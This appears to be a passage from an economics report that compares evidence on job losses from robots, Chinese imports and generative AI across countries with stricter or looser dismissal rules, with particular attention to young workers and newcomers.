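The average effect since ChatGPT's launch was about twice as large for young women (1.6%) as for young men (0.7%). Differences in occupation accounted for only a third of that gap.

Extra employment protection for older workers may make their jobs safer but make it harder for those who are out of work to find one. Georgieff cites evidence that this protection makes firms less willing to hire older workers and can lead firms to dismiss younger colleagues instead.

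In Spain, people born abroad are more likely than others to be on temporary contracts and, increasingly, on intermittent permanent contracts, which guarantee no minimum hours. The Spanish economic research foundation Fedea (2026) also reports that most of the recent moves out of work happened because contracts expired. These figures cover all jobs, including many that AI cannot do, so they show which workers are easy to let go but don't measure displacement by AI.

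### Freelancers and informal workers

A client who stops using a freelancer usually has no firing cost. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A large French company that had announced a mass dismissal on the release date might still have been consulting its staff four months later.

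*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises later studies of these platforms, which found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. Postings for image work fell by 17%, and even highly rated artists lost income. In fields such as machine-learning programming, where AI complements people's work, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Platform clients often buy one small task at a time, so a self-employed translator with long-standing customers might lose work more slowly.

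Informal workers, who have no legal protection or social insurance, make up around half the workforce in much of Latin America. They are less exposed to AI than formal workers, but they could still be affected if formal workers lose their jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a 1% fall in the price of AI. In the model, some of the formal workers replaced by AI move into informal work, but formal employment grows if AI makes formal workers more productive instead.

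The model assumes that people move freely between the two sectors and earn the same wage in both. A bank clerk who became a street vendor would probably earn much less, and would compete with existing vendors for customers.

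## What robots and Chinese imports did under different labour rules

If strict dismissal rules work as the theory predicts, a shock that makes workers redundant should push fewer people out of existing jobs in Germany than in the United States, and more of Germany's losses should fall on temporary staff and newcomers. Industrial robots and Chinese imports allow a test of this over a much longer period than AI does. From about 1990, factories in most rich countries installed robots and faced a surge of cheap goods from China, and economists have studied both shocks in many countries with nearly the same method.

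### How the studies compare regions

The method relies on differences in what regions produce. The main data on robots are broken down by country and industry but not by town, so researchers use a town's mix of industries to predict how many robots it would get.

Suppose the car industry installs 100 new robots per 1,000 workers and the food industry installs five. A town with 30% of its jobs in car plants and 10% in food factories has a predicted exposure of

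(0.30 × 100) + (0.10 × 5) = 30.5 robots per 1,000 workers.

A town with 2% of its jobs in cars and 20% in food has an exposure of only 3. Researchers compare how employment and wages changed in the two towns, allowing for differences such as the age and education of the workforce. Studies of Chinese competition make the same calculation using each industry's growth in imports per worker.

A car maker might buy robots because its cars are selling well, and hire more people for the same reason. To avoid mistaking the effect of strong sales for the effect of robots, the studies predict each industry's robots or imports from what happened in the same industry in other rich countries, since a sales boom for Bavarian car makers is unlikely to explain why French car plants bought robots.

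The comparison measures only differences between regions. If robots made every region a little richer or poorer, it would miss the change.

### Robots in the United States and Germany

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found that one more robot per 1,000 workers cut an American area's employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and its wages by 0.42%. If about six in ten people in the area have jobs, each robot eliminates roughly three jobs. The study covered robot use in 19 industries between 1990 and 2007, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, which gives a range of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for the employment effect.

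*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis for 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014 and found almost no effect on total employment or average wages. It estimated that each robot eliminated 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added about two service jobs. Both estimates are imprecise, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level under the more cautious of the study's two methods of calculating the margin of error.

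Dauth and colleagues used social security records to follow individual workers and see who accounted for the fall in factory jobs. The table scales their results to a net loss of 100 manufacturing jobs.

| Group | Change in manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|
| Factory workers in 1994, still at the same plant in 2014 | +37 |
| Factory workers in 1994, at another local plant in 2014 | −54 |
| People who started their first job after 1994 | −53 |
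| People working in other sectors in 1994 | −11 |
| People without a job in 1994 | −19 |
| People from other regions | −1 |

Robots made existing workers more likely to stay at their original plant. Fewer moved to other factories, partly because more stayed and partly, Dauth and colleagues argue, because those who left found it harder to get another factory job. People who worked in factories in 1994 account for only about 17 of the 100 lost jobs. Most of the rest are jobs that young people would otherwise have taken.

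About three-quarters of the extra retention came from workers who changed occupation within their plant, usually to better-paid work with fewer routine tasks. Average earnings among the original workers hardly changed, because gains for those who stayed roughly offset losses for those who had to leave. Young people in exposed regions more often went to university and less often took apprenticeships, so starting outside manufacturing may not have left them worse off.

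This looks like the hiring freeze that the theory predicts for a country with high firing costs, and Dauth and colleagues offer the same interpretation. But a plant might also keep experienced staff because they know its machines and customers. To separate the two explanations, the researchers divided the regions by the share of workers in a union in 1993. The retention effect was twice as large in the more unionised half, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was a third as large.

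The union comparison is weak evidence for the effect of dismissal rules, because German dismissal law is national and cannot explain a difference between two German regions. Unions and works councils can make dismissal harder in practice, but they also bargain over pay and retraining. The margins of error are also wide, so the difference in retention could be chance. If protecting existing staff shifted losses onto newcomers, young people should have lost more factory jobs in the unionised regions. They lost about a third as many, though that difference could also be chance.

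American evidence fits the prediction about newcomers better. Huetsch studied local labour markets since 1980 and found that young people's wages and employment fell further relative to older workers' where more of the workers exposed to automation belonged to unions. Total employment in the exposed work also fell faster in those places. Huetsch attributes this to firms that find layoffs costly and so cut recruitment early, before they have adopted the technology. American law makes dismissal easy almost everywhere, so unions can apparently produce this pattern without strict legislation.

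Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023) question how much regional studies can show about age, because data on robots by industry cannot show whether the robots in a particular plant replaced its young workers or its old ones. They predict, based on research on how people learn, that robots complement young workers because the young adapt more easily to new tasks.

#### Why the totals differ

Robots displaced about half as many factory workers in Germany as in the United States, and, unlike in the United States, new service jobs made up for the loss. Labour rules might explain part of the smaller displacement, but they do not obviously explain the growth in service jobs. Nearly all of the new jobs were in firms that serve other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security companies, and they grew mainly where car plants had installed robots. Dauth and colleagues suggest that productivity gains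 were especially large in the car industry, which exports much of what it makes. A car maker that sells worldwide can respond to lower costs by producing more, and then buy more from nearby firms.

Studies of individual firms can show more favourable results than either of these. Spanish firms, for example, created jobs after investing in robots. According to Acemoglu (2025), firms that adopt robots are typically already more productive and may grow by taking business from rivals. An industry can therefore lose jobs while every adopter in it expands, and surveys of firms that use AI could mislead in the same way.

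### Job losses and hiring in 16 European countries

In *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe*, Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2024) studied how robots changed the chances of losing and finding a job in 16 European countries between 2000 and 2017. Robots slightly reduced job losses and had no effect on job finding, according to a summary by UNTANGLED, the research project that produced the study. An earlier working-paper version had also reported small gains in job finding, so the finding of no effect is fragile.

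Bachmann and colleagues found that labour costs were a major driver of the differences between countries, although fewer dismissals without more hiring might suggest the effect of strict employment protection. Robots raised employment on balance, and their effects were larger in countries with low or moderate labour costs than in those with high costs, especially for people in routine jobs. Labour cost is a poor proxy for dismissal law, since Denmark and France both have expensive labour but very different rules. The study also does not support the idea that robots lead to dismissals wherever the law is lenient.

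### Chinese imports in the United States

Chinese competition destroyed more jobs in the United States than robots did in Germany, and did so faster. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker cut the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Unemployment rose, more people left the labour force and wages fell. Dorn and Levell (2024) report in *Trade and inequality in Europe and the US* that about two-thirds of the lost household earnings came from people losing work and a third from lower pay.

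Employers who can dismiss people freely should also be readier to hire, so an economy with such rules might be expected to absorb such a shock quickly. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea by following both places and individual workers from 2000 to 2019.

NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* shows that employment recovered in areas exposed to import competition. After 2010, these areas gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. By 2019, their employment as a share of the initial working-age population was about 2 percentage points higher than it would have been with less exposure. The new jobs were mostly in lower-paying services such as shops, restaurants, schools and health care.

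Most of the original factory workers did not get those jobs. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid work, and less likely to take a job in another area. Women, graduates, immigrants and ethnic minorities filled many of the new jobs, often as their first job. Because few people moved out and others moved in, the share of residents with a job fell even as the number of jobs grew.

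This evidence seriously weakens the claim that easy dismissal helps displaced workers move on. It shows that a fluid labour market can recover through employers hiring different people. It doesn't show that stricter rules would have served the displaced workers better, because the factories that closed would have dismissed everyone under almost any law.

### The same imports in Europe

Several European studies followed the American design closely enough for Dorn and Levell to compare them. The first column of figures shows the fall in the share of working-age people in manufacturing for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. The second multiplies that fall by each country's average import growth over a decade. Both are in percentage points.

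| Country | Fall per $1,000 | Fall at average import growth | How the labour market adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2.1 | 2.6 | Other sectors added jobs |
| United States | 0.6 | 1.0 | Unemployment, exit from work, lower wages |
| Germany | 0.1 | A little over 0.4 | Exporting regions gained jobs |
| Norway | 0.1 | 0.2 | Unemployment, exit from work, some other private jobs |

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, because the studies cover different years and define regions differently. The Spanish figure is the least certain. *Made in China, Sold in Norway* (Balsvik, Jensen and Salvanes, 2014) quotes 1.3 for the same Spanish research, a figure that would still be about twice the American effect.

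#### Spain

In *Do differences in the exposure to Chinese imports lead to differences*, Donoso, Martín and Minondo studied Spanish provinces from 1999 to 2007, when imports from China grew sixfold. The provinces that competed most with Chinese goods lost the most factory jobs, but new jobs in other sectors made up for the losses. This happened during a building boom that ended in 2008, so other work was unusually easy to find for people who lost factory jobs.

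The large fall fits what happened in Spain after 2008, when employers cut temporary staff on a scale not seen in France, a comparison Dorn and Levell also make. But the provincial results do not separate permanent from temporary workers, so they cannot confirm that temporary contracts were the reason.

#### Norway

In Norway, each extra 10,000 kroner of Chinese imports per worker reduced the manufacturing share by 0.125 percentage points. At about 7,000 kroner to $1,000, the effect per dollar is roughly a seventh of the American one. Yet Balsvik and colleagues attribute almost 10% of the decline in Norwegian manufacturing to Chinese imports, about half the American proportion. The gap is narrower on this second measure partly because Norway's manufacturing share fell much less than America's, by about 1.5 percentage points between 1996 and 2007.

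The study detected factory job losses only among people without a college education. For this group, the same increase in imports cut manufacturing employment by 0.8% and raised other private employment by 0.5%. The number of unemployed rose by 1.8% and the number outside the labour force by 0.3%. Manufacturing wages did not change, but average earnings across the private sector fell by about 0.5%.

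Balsvik and colleagues had expected employment to adjust more than pay, because Norway sets wages centrally, has generous unemployment and disability benefits and, in their view, has rules that do little to stop firms from dismissing workers collectively when business is bad. If they are right about the rules, Norway had the smallest job losses in the table without strong protection against mass dismissal.

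#### Germany

Chinese imports reduced German manufacturing employment by about as much per dollar as they did in Norway. Trade with Eastern Europe mattered more to Germany. Dorn and Levell report that an extra 1,000 euros per worker of imports from Eastern Europe over a decade cut the manufacturing share by 0.97 percentage points, while the same amount of exports raised it by 0.90. Germany sold more to the region than it bought, and the gains from exports to Eastern Europe and China together outweighed the losses from imports.

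Those gains did not always reach the people who had lost out. Workers in German industries that faced more competition from Eastern Europe and China earned less afterwards, and the losses were largest among those who were generally paid the least.

#### Denmark

The Danish studies follow workers and firms, so they offer no figure comparable to the other four. When the European Union dropped its quotas on imported textiles in the early 2000s, Danish textile workers with no more than a high-school education lost earnings and hours of work, while their college-educated colleagues saw no significant change. More of the affected workers became unemployed, especially those with vocational qualifications that were useful only in manufacturing.

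Doubling a Danish firm's imports also lowered the hourly pay of its less-skilled workers by 3.9% the following year and by 1.1% three years later.

Flexicurity makes it easy to leave a Danish job, but moving to a different kind of work is still hard. In one model that Dorn and Levell cite, changing sector costs a Danish worker 10% to 19% of annual earnings. If competition permanently cut the prices of manufactured goods by 10%, it would take almost a decade for 90% of the resulting moves between industries to happen. Similarly, in a simulation of a US tariff cut, 95% of the moves took eight years. The models differ too much for a close comparison, but changing industry was slow and expensive in both countries despite their lenient rules on dismissal.

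### Whether strict rules predict the losses

Countries with stricter rules did not consistently have larger or smaller job losses. Spain and France had almost equally strict rules on paper before 2008. Spain's losses were far larger than those in the United States. France's were slightly larger than the American losses on a somewhat different measure, and France also had a large fall in other jobs. Italy's rules are stricter still, but its losses were between those of Norway and Germany. The United Kingdom and the United States have lenient rules and had similar losses of factory jobs, at 1.1 and 1.0 percentage points for their average import growth.

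Exports explain the national totals better. Across OECD countries, manufacturing employment fell most between 1999 and 2007 where imports from China outgrew exports to China by the most. Switzerland, whose exports to China grew faster than its imports, gained some factory jobs. Germany kept its trade with China roughly balanced by selling machinery and cars. But the relationship is not close. Britain, Canada and Norway had similar growth in net imports, yet manufacturing shrank much more in Britain than in the other two.

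Norway's mix of industries also protected it from Chinese competition. Food, paper and shipbuilding employed nearly half its factory workers in 1996, compared with about a quarter in the United States, and Chinese exports grew relatively little in those industries. Balsvik and colleagues measured how concentrated each country's factory jobs were in the industries where Chinese exports grew most, and found that Norway was the least exposed country in the OECD.

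The first column of figures in the table compares the effect of the same amount of imports, so exports and the mix of industries can't fully explain the differences between countries. Something else must have made $1,000 of Chinese goods more damaging in the United States than in Norway, unless differences between the studies account for it. Dorn and Levell suggest that the explanation is help for the unemployed, such as training and hiring subsidies. In 2007, Norway spent the most on such programmes relative to its unemployment, followed by Germany, while Britain and the United States spent the least. Spain also fits this explanation poorly, since it spent more than the United States but imports had a much larger effect there.

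The five countries differ in benefits, unions, exports and dismissal law, so comparing them cannot show which of these mattered. The German and Norwegian results are equally consistent with employment protection softening the shock and with it making no difference.

### Evidence closer to the rules themselves

Portugal offers a better test because it allows a comparison within one country. Branstetter, Kovak and colleagues (2019) compared two periods in *The China Shock and Employment in Portuguese Firms*. Between 1995 and 2000, Portuguese firms had little room to change staff numbers, hours or pay, and those that faced more Chinese competition adjusted mainly by closing. Between 2000 and 2007, when temporary contracts made up a larger share of employment, exposed firms survived with fewer staff, and the whole reduction came from temporary jobs.

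Of all the findings in these studies, the second result comes closest to isolating the effect of employment protection. Permanent and temporary workers at the same firm faced the same competitor at the same time, so exports, benefits and the state of the economy cannot explain why only one group shrank. If firms gave temporary staff the simplest tasks, that might explain some of the difference. The comparison between the two periods is weaker evidence, because Chinese competition became much stronger after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

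The first period also shows that dismissal rules can't always protect permanent staff, because a firm that cannot reduce its workforce may fail. The expense of keeping claims clerks is unlikely to force a profitable insurer to close, but a small translation agency might close if its competitors use AI.

Chile loosened its labour rules when it opened to trade in the 1970s, whereas Mexico kept high firing costs during its own reform in the 1980s, and workers moved between industries faster in Chile. Kambourov (2009), in *Labour Market Regulations and the Sectoral Reallocation of Workers*, used a model to isolate the effect of firing costs. In the model, workers' skills are useful only in their own industry, and employers must pay to dismiss them. Kambourov found that, in the model, if Chile had kept its old firing costs, workers would have changed industries 30% more slowly, and the country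 would have lost up to 30% of the gains in output and productivity in the years after the reform.

Only firing costs change between the two simulations, so they must account for the difference. But the result depends on the model, which assumes that growing industries can use the workers that shrinking ones let go. That was reasonable for a country about to export more fruit and copper. The American factory workers in the 2025 study, however, had growing industries nearby and on average still did not recover.

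### How AI differs from robots and imports

Germany adopted robots slowly. The average region gained 4.6 per 1,000 workers in twenty years. Over that time, even a plant where only 5% of staff leave each year would lose 64% of its original workforce without dismissing anyone, so German factories could avoid dismissals by waiting for workers to leave. The share of EU firms using AI more than doubled in two years, during which the same plant would lose less than 10% of its workforce. Most of those firms have not replaced anyone yet. If they start replacing workers at anything like the speed at which they adopted AI, attrition will not be enough, and the cost of dismissal will matter far more than it did for robots.

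AI also affects the kinds of jobs that absorbed earlier losses. German service firms took on the young people whom factories no longer hired, and factories moved their existing workers from routine tasks into more abstract ones. AI can do much of that abstract work, and it also affects IT, where some of the growing service firms were. Cleaning and security companies may still expand, but a claims clerk who joined one would probably take a large pay cut.

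Robots and imports hit particular towns. The German regions with the most robots were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants. Insurance offices, law firms and call centres are spread over many more places, so AI is less likely to badly damage a single local economy, including its shops and suppliers. But moving away would help less, because employers elsewhere would be cutting the same jobs. The damage would also be harder for researchers to measure, since comparing hard-hit regions with others reveals little when AI affects most cities to a similar degree.

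## What AI has done to employment so far, country by country

Most studies of AI's effect on jobs start from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Economists rank occupations by their exposure to AI, divide them into four or five groups, and compare how employment changed in each. They pay most attention to people in their early twenties, because when a firm stops hiring, it soon has fewer workers that age.

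If strict dismissal rules protect workers in general, people in occupations exposed to AI should have fared less badly in Europe than in the United States. If the rules mainly protect people who already have jobs, young Europeans should have fared at least as badly as young Americans, and experienced Europeans should have fared better than experienced Americans.

### The United States

The most recent and detailed figures come from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. After November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110,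 from a base of 100). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

The 19% is a gap between two groups, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, and employment across all ages rose by about 6%. Workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations gained about 10%.

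The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly changed. Firing costs cannot be the main reason for the drop in hiring in a country where dismissal is so cheap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that AI is better at the textbook knowledge graduates bring than at what people learn on the job.

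They also found that the falls were concentrated in occupations where, judging by records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work alongside AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. When they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18% to 9% and is only marginally significant. When they also control for interest rates and remote work, it is 8% and could be due to chance. Young graduates may therefore be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller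 in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large employers and exposed occupations.

Studies of job adverts disagree even within the United States. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, studied 368 million adverts and found that postings in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 8.6% relative to others in the same city, industry and month. The mix of junior and senior posts did not change. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, used adverts from the same supplier and found little sign of a fall specific to AI. Differences of a few percentage points between countries could therefore easily come from the studies' methods.

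### The same method on both sides of the Atlantic

*Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, avoids much of this problem by applying one method to the United States and the European Union. Its data come from Revelio Labs, which compiles online résumés and related sources. The sample covers firms with more than 300 positions in a region and contains 21.3 million job records in the United States and 9.5 million in the EU, from January 2021 to October 2025. The paper sorts jobs by Revelio's estimate of their seniority, not by the worker's age.

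Employment at entry level and one step above it, which the study calls junior level, fell by similar amounts in the EU and the United States after October 2022. Entry-level employment fell 8.1% in the EU and 8.6% in the United States, and junior-level employment fell 6.4% and 7.2%.

These totals combine the effects of AI with those of everything else that happened to the firms. A bank that lost customers in 2024 might have cut junior staff in every department. To remove such effects, Bagnoli and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm in the same month. They asked whether a firm's exposed junior jobs had declined relative to its least exposed junior jobs.

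| Level and exposure of the job | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level, second most exposed fifth | −2.8% | −2.8% |
| Entry level, most exposed fifth | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Junior level, second most exposed fifth | −5.0% | −5.1% |
| Junior level, most exposed fifth | −4.0% | −5.3% |

Suppose a bank had 100 people in its most exposed junior jobs in Frankfurt and 100 in New York when ChatGPT came out. If the bank followed these averages and the number of people in its least exposed junior jobs stayed constant, it would have about 96 in Frankfurt and 95 in New York three years later. Bagnoli and colleagues conclude that the differences are too small to show that either region was disrupted more.

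#### What this means for the idea of a European shield

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that strict rules protect Europeans early in their careers. They also count against the opposite claim, that firing costs make European employers especially unwilling to hire young people for work that AI may take over. If that were true, the falls in Europe should have been clearly larger.

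The comparison could still miss an effect of dismissal law. Because it compares jobs within a firm, it removes anything that affects all of the firm's junior jobs equally. If a French company responded to high firing costs by hiring fewer juniors for every kind of work, the estimates would not show it. The EU figure also averages firms in Denmark, where dismissal is cheap, with firms in Italy, where it is expensive, so it could hide a difference between those countries.

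Many of the firms are multinationals, and any company with more than 300 positions in each region is in both samples. If its head office freezes junior recruitment worldwide, both regions will show the same fall regardless of their laws. Smaller national firms might respond more to local rules, but the study excludes them.

If European firms used less AI than American firms over these three years, equal falls would mean either that each European adopter cut back more or that something other than AI caused part of the decline in both places.

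Bagnoli and colleagues use an unusual exposure measure, which scores tasks by the tone of news coverage about AI and that kind of work. They chose it after a trial on 30 large American companies because it showed the clearest differences in how far junior employment fell, from 1.9% in the least exposed fifth to 12.4% in the most exposed. With a standard measure, the range was 5.4% to 9.2%. Choosing a measure because it correlates with the outcome tends to exaggerate the link between them. This probably affects the size of the estimates more than the similarity between the regions, since the estimates for both regions use the same scores.

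#### Experienced staff

Above the junior levels, the two regions differ as one would expect from their employment protection. Among customer service representatives, employment fell at the two lowest levels in both regions. At the next level up, it grew in Europe and showed no clear change in the United States.

Bagnoli and colleagues also looked across all occupations in 800 randomly chosen firms, giving larger occupations more weight. In both regions, occupations more exposed to AI tended to make up a shrinking share of junior staff. The link was stronger in Europe, where the correlations at the two lowest seniority levels were −0.22 and −0.18, compared with −0.09 and −0.08 in the United States. At the top level, exposed occupations in Europe gained share. In the 300 largest American firms, they lost share even among senior staff.

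This looks like a labour market where protected staff stay and newcomers don't get in, though the evidence is weaker than the comparison within firms because this part of the analysis controls only for each firm's total size, not for other monthly shocks. It also measures rank, while protection against dismissal depends mostly on length of service, so a director who joined last year may be cheaper to dismiss than a clerk with twenty years' service. Bagnoli and colleagues say that institutions may help to explain the pattern, but they did not test dismissal rules.

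The data also count people in jobs but don't record how people leave them. Junior employment could fall because of less hiring, more departures or faster promotion. Faster promotion would move workers from junior jobs to the next level without anyone losing work.

### The Nordic countries

Nordic governments keep monthly records of nearly every employee, so researchers there do not have to rely on résumés or on one payroll company's clients. The countries are similar in many ways, although Denmark's dismissal rules are looser than the others'.

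#### Sweden

Sweden has the clearest reported decline in young workers' employment of any Nordic country. Lodefalk and colleagues found almost no gap for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs up to the end of 2023, but this group had fallen behind by 2.9% in the first half of 2024 and by 5.5% a year later. By then, 26- to 30-year-olds were 4.9% behind.

Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, so the effects of the two can be partly separated. Job adverts for the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to other occupations after the rate rise, and by a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, though the second fall could be due to chance. Most of the drop in Swedish vacancies therefore seems to have come from an ordinary economic slowdown.

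Outdated and missing occupation data could account for some of the decline in employment. The study's occupation records end in 2023, so for 2024 and 2025 it uses each person's last recorded occupation. A student who worked in a café in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 still counts as a café worker. People who first found work in 2024 often have no recorded occupation and drop out of the analysis. The share of workers with no recorded occupation rose from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025.

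Both problems could make young people seem to disappear from exposed jobs at about the time the decline begins. Lodefalk and colleagues argue that counting graduates in their student jobs makes the gap look smaller, but it seems more likely to make the gap look larger. They address the missing records more convincingly, by noting that only 13% of the young people who entered work in 2023 were in the most exposed occupations. Even so, the true Swedish decline may well be smaller than 5.5%.

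#### Norway

Norway should be a good place to detect an early effect, since 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe (AlphaGalileo, *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*). In *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Facius and Iacono (2026) followed the whole Norwegian workforce from 2015 to March 2025. They used three methods, and all their estimates for young workers in jobs exposed to AI were small and could have been due to chance. When they repeated the analysis with a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT, they found larger effects for most age groups, which suggests that part of the later decline continued an older trend.

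*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) extends the private-sector data to February 2026. Employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed, which is practically no difference. Young software developers fared worse, but 21- to 30-year-olds in exposed occupations as a whole did not.

Hernæs and Kostøl got a different result when they followed only full-time workers aged 22 to 25 in a fixed set of firms, as the American study does. The most and least exposed groups moved together until early 2025, when the most exposed group began to fall behind. By February 2026 the gap was about 30%, roughly twice what the same method had shown in the United States at an earlier date. They put little weight on this because the groups had also moved apart before ChatGPT. But if the gap persists, studies that stopped in March 2025 ended too early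 to show it.

#### Denmark

The Danish evidence is unusual because it measures who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records up to December 2024. Workers who used chatbots did no better or worse in earnings or hours than similar workers who did not, and the data rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 2%. Firms that adopted chatbots also showed no effect on earnings or hours.

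Early-career employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark, but the firms that adopted AI did not drive the fall. Studies that use exposure alone can therefore attribute a decline to AI when it has other causes. AI could still have contributed in Denmark, since a firm might stop recruiting because it expects to use AI later, or because it has lost customers to a competitor that already uses it.

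A later study by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler found that Danish firms using AI had cut back on hiring, which suggests a larger effect. The two studies can both be right if AI has reduced hiring without changing existing workers' hours and pay.

#### Finland

In Finland, *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* covers every wage earner for two years after ChatGPT's release and reports no significant difference in employment or wages between more and less exposed occupations. It did not look at young workers separately, but Kauhanen and Rouvinen did in 2026, using the same design as the American study. Lodefalk and colleagues summarise their result as no effect or, if anything, a slightly positive one for the young.

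Studies of Sweden and Finland found opposite results, even though both used population records and nearly the same method. Hernæs and Kostøl conclude that the Nordic countries' institutions are too similar to explain on their own why the Nordic results differ.

### Britain, Germany and the rest of Europe

Britain has looser dismissal rules than most of Europe, and its results resemble America's. Klein Teeselink's 2025 study found that junior roles fell by 5.8% at exposed firms, mainly because the firms hired less. King's College London (2025) reported that adverts for highly exposed occupations fell by 23.4% and the salaries they offered fell by 6.3%. Most of the other studies found no change in wages, but advertised salaries apply only to new recruits and can fall while existing staff earn the same. Employment fell most at high-paying firms, by 9.6%.

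*AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) combined German job vacancies with official employment records from 2017 to 2023. It found that AI benefited workers with expert skills and hurt those without them. Almost all of that period came before ChatGPT, so the study mainly concerns older kinds of AI.

The Kiel Institute's *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026) found that firms that use AI intensively hire skilled workers more often, while simple office work declines and total employment stays about the same. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) also found no short-run job cuts among European firms that adopted AI, which became about 4% more productive. But adopters can keep their staff by taking business from rivals, as firms that installed robots did, so their industries may still have lost jobs.

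Much less evidence exists for the countries where dismissal is hardest. In March 2026, Lodefalk and colleagues compared their results with those of 11 other studies. Six covered the United States, two Finland, and one each Britain, Germany and Denmark. None covered Italy, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, so the comparison leaves out the countries where strict dismissal rules should matter most. Palladino and colleagues have found less hiring of young French workers in jobs exposed to AI, but only on permanent contracts.

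### The national results side by side

The numbers in the second column are from Apollo's ranking of 40 countries by their OECD scores for open-ended contracts, where 1 is the strictest. For the other countries, the column describes the rules in words.

| Country | Dismissal rules | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40th | June 2026 | Ages 22–25 in exposed jobs 19% below less exposed peers |
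| United Kingdom | 33rd | Published 2025 | Junior roles down 5.8% at exposed firms |
| Denmark | 31st | December 2024 | Using AI had no effect on earnings or hours |
| Germany | 21st | 2023 | Experts gained, other workers lost |
| Norway | Strong protection, according to Hernæs and Kostøl | February 2026 | No gap at ages 21–30, but a late one of about 30% at ages 22–25 |
| Finland | Institutions similar to Norway's | Late 2024 | No significant change in employment or wages |
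| Sweden | Seniority rules favour long-serving staff | First half of 2025 | Ages 22–25 in exposed jobs down 5.5% within employers |
| EU, large firms | Varies by country | October 2025 | Exposed junior-level jobs down 4–5% within firms |
| United States, large firms | 40th | October 2025 | Exposed junior-level jobs down about 5% within firms |

The estimates depend on each study's method, so the first few rows don't establish that looser rules mean larger losses. The gap in the United States is 19% in a study that simply compares groups of 22- to 25-year-olds, but about 5% in one that compares junior jobs within the same large firm. The gap differs more between these two methods than it does between most of the countries.

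The date when the data end matters nearly as much. The American gap grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026, and almost all of the Norwegian gap at ages 22 to 25 appeared after spring 2025. The results for Denmark and Finland might be different with another year of data.

The studies also measure exposure differently. The American payroll study and the main Norwegian one use ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task, the Swedish one uses AI's scores on technical tests, and the Danish one uses people's own reports. An occupation can be in the most exposed group on one measure but not on another.

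Interest rates rose at different times and by different amounts across countries. Norway's central bank raised its rate from zero in September 2021 to 4.5% by January 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. Software companies and their young recruits may be unusually sensitive to borrowing costs. In the American data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the gap, but this result may not hold in countries with different rates or industries.

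AI use also varies by country, but the variation doesn't match the employment results. Norwegian workers used generative AI more than twice as much as the EU average, yet Norway as a whole shows almost no difference between exposed and unexposed occupations.

### Studies that include employment protection

At least one study has examined whether AI's effects vary with the strictness of each country's dismissal rules. Klein Teeselink and Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that adverts fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could automate many tasks.

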